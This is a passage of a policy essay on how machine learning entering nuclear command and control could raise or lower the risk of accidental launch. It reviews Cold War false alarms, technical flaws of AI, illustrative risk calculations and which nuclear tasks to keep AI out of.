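# Preventing accidental nuclear use as AI enters nuclear command: policy and psychological measures that do not wait for better AI

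## How a missile warning becomes a launch decision, and where AI enters

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn a government of nuclear attack and carry its launch orders to its forces. Every nuclear-armed state has such a system, and the American one is the best documented. The American system comprises perhaps 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to spend $154 billion maintaining and modernising it between 2025 and 2034.

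NC3 has to guarantee that a valid launch order gets through, even during an attack. It also has to prevent unauthorised launches, by people without the authority to fire, and inadvertent ones, which people with that authority order because of a false warning, a misreading or an error. Locks and codes offer little protection against inadvertent launches, since the people giving the order are authorised to unlock the weapons. The information behind the order has to be right, and much of it comes from the early-warning satellites, radars and crews that detect missile launches and judge whether an attack is under way.

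Militaries are now looking to machine learning for help with this work. A machine-learning system derives its rules from statistical patterns in past data, whereas older software follows rules a programmer wrote.

### From sensor to launch order

The first sign of a missile launch is the heat of the rising missile's plume, which American satellites detect with infrared sensors. These satellites watch the whole globe from geosynchronous and highly elliptical orbits, while ground-based radars track the missile itself. Both send data to the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, which is meant to establish whether an attack on North America, US assets or allies is really occurring. The assessment draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, an approach the military calls dual phenomenology.

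*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early warning as semi-automated, in that software helps to detect and track missiles and operators interpret the data. In the United States, warnings come together at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian command in Colorado. Its crews have to tell an attack from a missile test or a fault in their own equipment, and the number of missiles and their trajectories help them do so.

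If the warning survives their scrutiny, it reaches the president through a conference call. A separate Congressional Research Service paper on the authority to launch describes the next steps. On the call, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other senior officers describe the apparent attack, assess it and explain the options. A military aide who is always close by carries the "football", a case that reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose one of those plans or, if there is time, ask US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, to draw up another. To give an order, he identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The order goes to the Pentagon and to STRATCOM, which then prepares the chosen weapons for launch.

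The president does not need anyone else's agreement to order a nuclear launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Former CIA director Michael Hayden has described the arrangement as "designed for speed and decisiveness".

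A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that, which on some estimates leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide. This deadline applies only if the president wants to retaliate before the warheads land, a practice called launch on warning, though American planners often say "launch under attack". Rautenbach (2022) writes in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* that both Russia and the United States depend on it. The Congressional Research Service is more guarded and treats prompt launch as one option among several, because bombers can leave their bases early and missiles on submarines might survive a first strike, so a president could choose to wait.

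Officials doubted the prompt option soon after it entered the US war plan. In the autumn of 1979, Lieutenant Colonel William Odom of the White House national security staff argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack. Odom, who would soon be making the telephone calls about false alarms himself, added that the retaliation would hit "empty Soviet silos". The National Security Archive (2019), a group at George Washington University that obtains and posts declassified documents, published his memorandum.

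### How other states differ

The Soviet Union went further with automation, developing Perimeter in the 1980s, a semi-automatic system meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. Under specified conditions, such as nuclear detonations combined with a loss of contact with political and military leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could fire command rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos. It is uncertain whether Russia still operates the system. Rautenbach describes it as still in use, while the National Security Archive said in 2012 only that it may have been operational as late as the early 1990s.

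Much less is public about the other nuclear states. In 2022, Britain and France adopted versions of a US pledge to keep a human in the loop for nuclear employment, and in 2024 China joined the United States in a simpler statement. These pledges concern the decision to use a weapon and contain little about how a warning reaches the person who decides. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how each country is integrating AI into its military is "obviously a well-kept secret". Because of this secrecy, most of the evidence on false alarms is American.

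### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed some 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. It looked like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The warning appeared at NORAD, at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces, at the Pentagon's command centre and at that centre's alternate site, which seemed to rule out a local glitch. Missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. At least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

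There were no missiles. Software simulating a Soviet attack for a test of NORAD's computers had somehow reached the live warning display. Press reports at the time blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, and that account is still repeated. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects it and adds that NORAD's commander later admitted that the "precise mode of failure" could not be replicated.

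The satellites had detected no launch, which showed that the alarm was false. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts that discovery six minutes after the alarm. This is hard to reconcile with a later National Security Archive posting, according to which NORAD concluded that an attack *was* under way eight minutes after the missiles appeared on the screens. Either way, the main lesson is that agreement between the displays at four command posts was very weak evidence, because the same false data had reached all of them.

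The next serious failure came in the early hours of 3 June 1980. A NORAD computer routinely sent other command posts messages reporting "000" missiles launched. That night some of the zeros turned into 2s, so the messages showed 2 submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, the president's command aircraft taxied into position near Washington, and another command aircraft took off in the Pacific. Once again the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off further action.

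Three days later, almost identical data appeared. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum from the same afternoon, records a milder reaction. Some bomber crews scrambled and started their engines, but the alert did not escalate to a threat assessment conference and the president's command aircraft did not move. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent computer chip and faulty message design, but Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. Investigators therefore had a probable cause for the June alarms and no full explanation for the one in November. NORAD changed its rules on evidence in 1980.

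One of these alarms led to the best-known telephone call of the period, when Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles in flight. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom's second call raised the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The 2012 account dates this to November 1979, following the memoirs of the former CIA director Robert Gates, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date looks more likely because the June fault typed 2s in place of zeros, which could easily produce 2,200, while the November screens had shown 1,400.

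In September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty when the Soviet early-warning system signaled, with its highest level of confidence, that five American missiles were on their way. Petrov reported a false alarm. He doubted the system's accuracy, and an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him because Soviet doctrine was that an American first strike would be far larger. The usual explanation for the error is that satellite sensors mistook sunlight glinting off high clouds for missile plumes.

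American officers could check their displays against sensor data. Petrov had to rely mostly on his own judgement of the machine and of the adversary. His response was the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine does not flag. Researchers have since measured this bias in other settings.

### How close they came

Such episodes happened repeatedly. Kimball counts three further malfunctions that set off the American warning system within months of November 1979, making four in about seven months. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote at the time that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. In 1960, echoes from the moon picked up by a radar in Greenland had led to a report of a missile attack. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's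 “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes another report, of a submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon, which left Odom wondering what to do with "the remaining four or five minutes".

How close any of this came to war is disputed. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) records that defense officials told reporters in 1979 that the military had been sceptical of the alert and had not thought it urgent enough to notify top leaders. Brown gave Carter the fullest reassurance. He wrote that another malfunction would probably cause another false alert some day, but that "human safeguards", meaning people reading the data, left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Some present-day defenders of prompt launch similarly argue that a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out Russian attack.

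Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, thinks Brown's confidence was misplaced. If the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, he argues, commanders might have been jumpier and launched bombers or worse. He also thinks the command organization is reluctant to learn and blames a cheap chip or a careless technician for faults in the design of the whole system. Bruce Blair, an analyst of nuclear command, argues that the safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, after launch under attack became part of the war plan. The Soviet reaction was another danger. Journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, and a US official could say only that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards too. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

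The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) probably overstates the case when it says that only the doubts of one officer, Petrov, stopped a Soviet retaliatory launch. Petrov's task was to report, and the decision lay with people above him who might have had doubts of their own. The timing was still very bad. According to a US intelligence review described in the same article, Soviet leaders believed that Washington was seeking the means for a possible first strike, and within two months a war scare had put their strategic forces on alert.

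Sagan's argument seems stronger, though it does not yield a probability. People caught every one of these errors, which supports Brown. But the historical record would be very different if they had missed one. The American alarms also all came outside an acute crisis, so they are weak evidence of how the same crews would perform during one.

### What AI does in NC3 in late 2026

The errors of 1979 and 1980 came from conventional computers, and it is hard to tell how much machine learning the same systems now use. The experts brought together in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) expected nuclear applications of AI to be far more mundane than those in popular culture, and public information so far supports that expectation.

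The most direct official statement came in March 2026, when STRATCOM's commander, Admiral Richard Correll, said that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) compares this with the previous commander's remark in October 2024 that AI would give the United States "decision advantage", and the change in tone is noticeable. But the March statement covers the whole command, including planning and intelligence staffs as well as nuclear forces, and does not establish whether any machine-learning system sits between a sensor and the president. In August, Correll said that AI's presence in future conflict was no longer in question because "It already is", as reported by Breaking Defense's *No such thing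 as a regional conflict anymore, STRATCOM chief says* (2026), but that claim was about war in general.

Outside analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions, and had used AI to support intelligence work and planning in the war with Iran. Cybersecurity was the only NC3 application they named as progressing. Their judgement is compatible with the March statement, because a command can rely on AI for much of its data analysis while the warning and launch chain changes slowly.

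Some work under development is closer to that chain. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was building machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. If it works, crews would have fewer false alarms to dismiss.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited bids for a newer and more ambitious project, the "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The software is meant to combine live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence into one picture of space and missile threats, and to display results within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. These are requirements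 from a solicitation, with bids due on 24 September, not a description of a working system. Peck presents it as a missile-defence project. Any link to nuclear warning is an inference, though a natural one, because both jobs involve spotting and identifying missiles.

The unit wants alerts with confidence scores that can support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until a person decides. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human *out* of the loop, it acts with no person in a position to intervene. The same software could therefore serve all three arrangements, and whoever sets up the workflow would choose between them.

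As far as is publicly known, other uses are only proposals. Agahi describes software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and software that would detect failing instruments from odd sensor readings. The second idea addresses the kind of technical fault that has occurred before, but the software would also have to monitor computers and message links, because the sensors were working during the false alarms of June 1980. Agahi also cautions that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, which takes political and military context that AI may lack. Petrov relied on such context when he reasoned about the five missiles.

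Experts disagree about how much of NC3 should use AI. Chris McGuire, who worked on the question at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex". He expects large benefits for early warning and detection, and said that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. Kimball, who delivered the Arms Control Association's remarks, fears that the speed AI makes possible will erode human oversight of the plans and decisions leading up to that decision. He is inferring this risk, since no public record shows an AI error in a nuclear warning system. Official US policy, set out in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, is to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Read literally, "informing" would extend this requirement to the software used to warn the president that an attack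 has begun.

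## Why the measures cannot wait for better AI, and how to judge them

If software helps warn a president that an attack has begun, its errors could matter as much as the stray test data of 1979 and the faulty chip of 1980. Fixing the software before using it may not be enough, because machine-learning systems have technical flaws that persist even when nothing has broken. Rautenbach describes a machine that follows its instructions exactly but does not do what its programmers wanted.

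A stopgap measure is a change in policy, procedure or training that lowers the risk of a mistaken launch without fixing the AI's flaws. Such measures are worthwhile if those flaws are serious in warning systems and if states will use the AI before anyone fixes them.

### Four technical flaws

Brittleness is sharp failure on inputs unlike the training data. Rautenbach gives the example of a program that consistently beat Atari games until the graduate students who had trained it added one or two random pixels to the screen. Some of the best image classifiers failed on pictures of rotated objects. A missile classifier could fail in the same way when sunlight strikes high clouds at an unfamiliar angle, which probably caused the Soviet alarm of 1983. It would still have to choose a category, and it might give a high confidence score to the wrong one. The score reflects how well an input fits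 the learned patterns and may be a poor guide to whether the training covered the situation. The confidence scores that the Pentagon wants in its new threat-tracking software may therefore protect crews less than they appear to.

Such errors are hard to diagnose because trained systems are opaque. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) explains that a trained system stores everything it has learned in a vast set of numbers, which people generally cannot turn back into rules they understand. A duty officer who receives a launch report could not tell whether the software had reacted to a missile plume or to the edge of a cloud. After the alarms of June 1980, investigators could trace the problem to a chip and a badly designed message. Lin goes further and argues that machine learning alone can never supply a causal explanation for its conclusions. That may prove too strong,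 since researchers are working on tools to interpret these systems, but a crew would need an explanation it could check within minutes.

The data are also incomplete, because nobody has records of a nuclear attack. Rautenbach notes that launches of older ballistic missiles are extensively recorded, but that newer and less tested models may require simulation. The software would then learn partly from its designers' idea of what an attack looks like. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) describes civilian satellite software with a milder version of this problem. It looks for fires in infrared images under "extreme class imbalance", meaning that burning pixels are a tiny minority, but its developers still have real fires to learn from.

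Existing data can also be skewed. An Amazon recruitment program learned to prefer men because most of the successful applicants in its training data were men, and the company abandoned it. Software trained on intelligence files could similarly learn to treat a rival's routine exercises as hostile if past analysts had tended to do so.

An adversary can also cause errors on purpose. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, describe adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted so that a trained system reliably gets them wrong. A state might use one to disguise a real launch. In Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023), Oliver Guest raises the possibility that a third party might make a warning system display a false attack to start a war between two other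 countries. Guest adds that leaders who suspect hacking may no longer be reassured when a warning screen shows no attack.

### How much has improved

In 2019, Avin and Amadae knew of no robust defence against adversarial examples, despite several years of heavy research. Detection has improved since then. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a survey of a technique close to the one missile warning needs, credits deep learning with rapid progress in civilian and military fields. It also describes a 2024 competition for algorithms that learn from very sparse labels. Such algorithms would help where labelled data are scarce, but they still need examples of the target.

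The other flaws give less reason for optimism. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions, but acknowledges that they are improving rapidly. This is the expert judgement of a US lieutenant general rather than a measurement. It is also a year old and concerns language models, not infrared classifiers. On deception, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) still lists adversarial manipulation among the ways AI could cause escalation, along with drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from the training data. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, write that the safeguards developers add to general-purpose models after testing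 them for harmful outputs have consistently proved insufficient.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how well the most important systems perform. It seems reasonable to assume that good systems make fewer errors than they did in 2019 and that all four kinds of error remain possible.

### Whether a fix could come in time

Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, holds that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly. Safeguards add more parts and can themselves cause accidents. In 2018 and 2019 an automatic safety feature on the Boeing 737 MAX responded to faulty sensor readings by pushing down the noses of two airliners, and both crashed. Shanahan fears something similar in nuclear command, where an error in one AI model could spread to others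 that use its output. But the theory is a weak argument on its own, because it gives no accident rate and the US Navy's submarine safety record suggests that an organisation can make accidents very rare.

The difficulty of testing rare cases is a stronger reason not to wait for better AI. Safety engineers grade protective equipment by its probability of failing when needed. In the scale that Khlaaf and West reproduce, the highest grade allows between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. A simulator can easily generate 30,000 attacks and false alarms, but passing those trials would show only that the software copes with the simulator. Its performance in a real crisis would depend on how closely the simulator resembles that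 crisis.

States may not wait for the answer, although the evidence on their plans is mixed. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes simpler forms of AI as already in use in areas including early-warning sensors. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. Shanahan does expect states to integrate AI into NC3 over the next decade, and he considers its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain".

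The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed services also relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate NC3, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as "racing" to add AI to nuclear command. Even a perceived race can weaken caution. Khlaaf and West argue that developers already use competition with China to justify lower safety standards than the United States set for nuclear technology during the Cold War. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

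These flaws may not be permanent. The case for acting now requires only that developers cannot yet demonstrate very low failure rates and that governments are unlikely to wait for such evidence before bringing AI into nuclear command.

### The argument that AI would reduce the risk

Machine learning might also prevent some errors that people and older computers make. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, explain that it could reduce both false positives (reports of attacks that are not happening) and false negatives (real attacks that the system misses). Early-warning systems produce more data than people can read in the time available, and software does not get tired or frightened. A state with better warning might also be a less tempting target for a surprise attack. But Schwartz and Horowitz find that nearly all scholars, including the relative optimists, see substantial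 risk in removing people from decisions about nuclear use.

Whether AI would have helped in the past depends on where in the system it was placed. Lin argues that an AI combining all early-warning data would "almost certainly" have classified the November 1979 test data as a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains everything that the sensors would report. The argument is convincing if the simulated data enter the system upstream of the AI. But in 1979 the satellites had detected nothing, so software that read the sensors directly could have flagged the contradiction, perhaps faster than the officers did.

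Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a safety standard for AI because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their objection seems right for nuclear warning, where an AI system could make fewer mistakes than the average operator and still not be safe enough. Supervisors know from long experience how tired officers go wrong and can plan shifts and checks around it, but they have no such experience with a new model. Every command post that runs the same model could also make the same mistake at the same moment.

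Some sceptics also doubt the danger itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. That may well be true of a machine acting alone, but an inadvertent launch requires only that leaders believe a wrong report.

### A numerical limit on failure

If AI can both lower and raise the risk, governments could try to measure the net effect. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes that nuclear states agree to keep the probability of accidental launch below a set limit, for instance 1 in 10,000,000 per year, and let each state decide how to meet it.

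Civil nuclear regulation is the model for judging these measures. American regulators at first prescribed specific safety features for reactors. After the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and the Three Mile Island accident, they came to rely more on estimated probabilities, and by 1986 they had a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. The regulators compare this approach to requiring that a parachute open above 5,000 feet, whether a ripcord or an automatic device opens it.

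To apply this to nuclear command, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts from one fault and branches at every safeguard. Saltini and Pan start from an AI system that invents threat data. Other systems may correct the data automatically, or operators may compare them with the original sensor readings. If both safeguards fail, planners prepare strike options based on the false data. Analysts would estimate the probability of each branch, calculate the chance that every safeguard fails, and add up the results for all the faults they can think of. If the total exceeded the limit, the state would have to strengthen a safeguard or remove the AI from that task.

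The proposal usefully covers old computers and human procedures as well as AI, and it would show when a human-control pledge did little to reduce the risk. Its weakness is that nobody can confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000,000 a year by observation, so the figure would depend on estimates of how people behave in crises that have mostly never occurred. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these techniques deal poorly with human and organisational factors, and that states may find confident estimates infeasible. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole American system during a real crisis.

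Public estimates of the total danger are even rougher. Guest thinks narrow AI makes nuclear war over 30 years around 30 per cent more likely than it would otherwise be, and attributes roughly a third of that increase to delegating launch decisions. He presents these numbers as subjective views without formal modelling. For now, numerical methods are better for comparing two arrangements of the same system than for certifying that either is safe.

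### Rautenbach's sorting of the options

In 2022, Peter Rautenbach sorted the available responses by how much they would reduce the risk and how feasible they were. He called two unsatisfactory and three potentially beneficial. He classed keeping a human in the loop separately, as a complicated solution.

| Option | His category | Effect on risk | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI out of nuclear command entirely | Unsatisfactory | High | Unrealistic |
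| Remove the technical flaws | Unsatisfactory | High if successful | Unlikely to succeed |
| Change nuclear posture to give leaders more time | Potentially beneficial | Very high | Very low in the political climate of 2022 |
| Train the people who use the systems | Potentially beneficial | Low to medium | High |
| Agree on confidence-building measures | Potentially beneficial | Varies and is hard to assess | Varies widely |
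| Keep a human in the loop | Complicated | Useful but insufficient alone | Difficult at machine speed |

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as declarations or hotlines, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Rautenbach doubted that keeping a human in the loop would be enough, because events might move too fast, the person could not see the reasons behind the system's recommendations, and automation bias might lead them to approve whatever it recommended.

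These ratings are one analyst's judgements, made in the year Russia invaded Ukraine, and they are not entirely consistent. Rautenbach dismissed a total ban on AI as unrealistic but recommended changes in posture that he considered almost as hard to achieve. One difference is that the extra time those changes allow would help against false alarms from any source, including older computers. He also treated exclusion as all or nothing, although a state could keep AI out of some tasks and allow it in others. His central distinction is still useful because a government can act on policy and people while the technical flaws remain.

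### How a more accurate AI could raise the risk

A simple calculation shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a warning system meets 10 ambiguous events a year, such as unannounced rocket launches or strange reflections. The software reports 1 in 100 of them as an attack, people fail to catch 1 in 100 of those errors, and leaders launch on 1 in 10 of the errors that get through. The expected number of mistaken launches per year is then:

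10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose a new AI system makes a tenth as many errors, so it wrongly reports 1 event in 1,000 as an attack. If people stayed equally alert, the risk would fall to 1 in 100,000. But if they trusted the system so much that they missed 1 in 5 of its errors, the risk would be 1 in 5,000, double what it was with the old system.

| Invented case | Ambiguous events a year | Reported as attack | Not caught by people | Launched upon | Risk per year |
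|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Better AI, equally alert people | 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Better AI, too much trust | 10 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Existing system in a crisis year | 20 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 in 100 |

The break-even point is when people miss 1 in 10 false alarms. If they miss more, the better AI makes the whole system more dangerous. The historical record doesn't rule out a rate that high. Even if people missed one false alarm in five, they would still have about a one-in-four chance of catching six in a row, which is roughly the number of well-known cases. The successes of the Cold War are therefore compatible with human judgment being a much weaker safeguard than Harold Brown believed.

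Multiplying the factors treats them as independent, but they are connected in several ways. Greater accuracy encourages operators to trust the system. In the example, the existing system produces a false attack report about once in ten years and the better AI about once in a century, so most crews would never get practice at rejecting one. Yet doubt would still be justified, because if a real attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year and the better AI never missed one, about ten of every eleven attack reports would be false. A shared cause can also defeat several safeguards at once, for example when operators see only the AI's summary or when data from two sensors passes through the same faulty computer.

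A crisis affects nearly every factor at once. Rivals move forces and test weapons, which creates more ambiguous events, while crews and leaders become more ready to believe that an attack is under way. In the last row of the table, these changes make the risk a hundred times higher than in a calm year. If one year in 20 were like that, crisis years would account for more than four-fifths of the long-run risk. An analyst who multiplied the long-run averages of the factors would underestimate the total risk about threefold. An event tree can represent these connections if the probability of each branch depends on what has already gone wrong, but those conditional probabilities are the hardest to estimate.

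### Four tests for any measure

An official considering a measure can use the chain to ask four questions about it:

- Which factor does it lower? Launch notifications between rivals could reduce the number of ambiguous events, training could help people catch errors, and a longer decision time could make leaders less likely to act on the errors that remain. A measure that affects none of the factors may still have diplomatic value, but it does not directly prevent a mistaken launch.
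- Does it work when the AI is wrong? A rule that tells operators to check any alert with a low confidence score fails this test, since the dangerous error is the one that the system reports with high confidence.
- What new risk does it bring? The chain counts only false alarms. A measure that makes people doubt every warning could cause them to miss a real attack, and one that delays retaliation could make a rival think that a first strike would succeed.
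- Would states adopt it? Steps that a government can take alone and in secret face fewer obstacles than those that require a rival's consent or inspections.

Improving the AI does well on the fourth question, because militaries already want more accurate warning. Better software misreports a smaller share of events, but it doesn't protect against the errors that remain, and because people trust it more, they could be less likely to catch them.

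## Choosing which nuclear tasks to keep AI out of

The simplest way to protect a task from machine-learning errors is not to use machine learning for it. A government can do this in its own systems without a rival's consent, and the protection does not depend on how good the AI is. The drawback is losing whatever the AI would have done better than people or older software, which varies widely from task to task.

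### Four places to draw the line

The strictest option keeps AI out of NC3 entirely, from the radios to the president's briefing. Few people defend this. *Bad Idea*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, condemns integrating AI with NC3 in its full title, but its text accepts AI for monitoring nuclear facilities, cyber defence and even some decision support. Its main objection is to automated launch. A complete exclusion would prevent every AI error that starts inside NC3, but it would need a careful definition of AI. As Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a word processor that finishes a typist's sentence already uses AI. One workable definition would count only machine learning as AI. That would still permit rules-based programs, which Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, describes as consistent and replicable. Such programs can still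 fail in situations that no rule covers.

A narrower exclusion would keep AI out of judging whether an attack is under way and out of advising on the response. This would prevent AI from confidently reporting a false attack or making a persuasive but mistaken recommendation to retaliate. The option has no prominent advocate, but Shanahan's view that language models are unfit for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions and Lin's warning that judging intent is an inherently risky job for AI both lend it some support.

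The third option bars AI only from the launch order. Messmer wants every nuclear-armed state to join the US–Chinese statement on this point or to make its own. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) likewise advises against automated retaliation. The ban would prevent a machine from launching by itself, but it would do little about inadvertent launches, which people order. It would still allow the chain Lin imagines, in which AI handles everything from the satellite data to a high-confidence recommendation and a leader with no other information then decides. AI Frontiers argues that the US–Chinese statement was easy to agree on because neither president would ever have considered handing over the decision. If so, the ban mostly forbids something that few governments want.

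The loosest option is to approve uses case by case. Lin considers a use less risky if mistakes matter little, industry is pursuing something similar, people have time to review the output, they can check it against a clear ground truth, the rest of the system can run without it, and an independent mechanism can limit the damage when it fails. He says only that a use makes more sense the more of these conditions it meets, so a proposal could meet most of them even if an error could contribute to a launch. For such uses, it would be safer to require both time for review and the ability to run without the AI.

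### Sorting the tasks

Asking how an error would reach a decision-maker, and whether anyone could notice it in time, separates the tasks better than the general label "NC3" does. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the answers.

| Task | How an error would reach a decision-maker | Could anyone notice in time? | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | As a broken part or a faulty sensor | Usually, by inspection | Allow |
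| Cyber defence | As a missing message, or as false data from an intruder | Sometimes | Allow if people can quickly restore links |
| Order transmission | As an order that arrives late or not at all | Yes, if receivers acknowledge orders | Allow for routing only |
| Sensor filtering | As a false track, or as a real missile missing from the screen | Only if crews can see the unfiltered data | Allow alongside unfiltered data |
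| Attack assessment | Directly, as a report that an attack is under way | Rarely | Exclude |
| Drafting strike options | As a flawed or incomplete list | In peacetime yes, in a crisis hardly | Exclude during a crisis |

Maintenance meets most of Lin's conditions, since an engineer can remove and test a suspect part. Maintaining warning equipment needs more care. A faulty cheap chip probably caused the false alarms of June 1980, and software that missed a similar fault could lead to another false alarm.

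Hruby and Miller think that a modernised digital NC3 may need automated, AI-enabled cyber defences such as spam filters and intrusion detectors, which they say other organisations have used since at least 2005. These defences also give attackers something new to subvert, and they can cut off a working link by mistake. Such a mistake could be serious in Russia, where lost contact with the leadership is one of the conditions for activating Perimeter. Hruby and Miller cite the risk researcher Anthony Barrett, who suggests that Perimeter could launch if a terrorist attack severed communications. A defensive program that isolated the wrong network might sever them too.

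AI could help transmit orders by finding a working route through a damaged network. Hruby and Miller expect this to improve stability, because commanders who trust their communications to recover have less reason to escalate quickly. But AI does not need access to the message to choose a route, so it should have no part in composing or authenticating an order.

Sensor filtering is harder to judge because a crew can see only one of its two kinds of error. They can question a false track that appears on the screen, but they never see a real missile that the filter has deleted. The danger of deletion is greatest for hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight and have produced little real data for training.

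AI is attractive for attack assessment because it is fast. Hruby and Miller describe a case where a satellite detects a launch from a site where analysts had already seen preparations, and the warning goes out before any other sensor confirms it. Leaders would gain time, but they would begin their conference with only one sensor's detection and an inference from the earlier preparations. Hruby and Miller concede that the people in the loop may find it hard to spot an AI error or reach an independent result fast enough. Russia's existing procedure gives people even less opportunity to check the warning. The automated warning goes to the leadership, while the duty officer uses a separate channel to argue that it is a mistake.

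Strike planning already involves elaborate calculations of blast and radiation that account for weather and population, and conventional software can do them. AI might add forecasts of how a conflict would unfold, perhaps by simulating both sides. The hardest error to catch would be an omission, because a president choosing among three options cannot see a fourth that the software discarded. Hruby and Miller propose that any such system always offer a non-nuclear response, which would prevent the worst omission. In peacetime, planners have months to find other omissions.

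### The case for letting AI in

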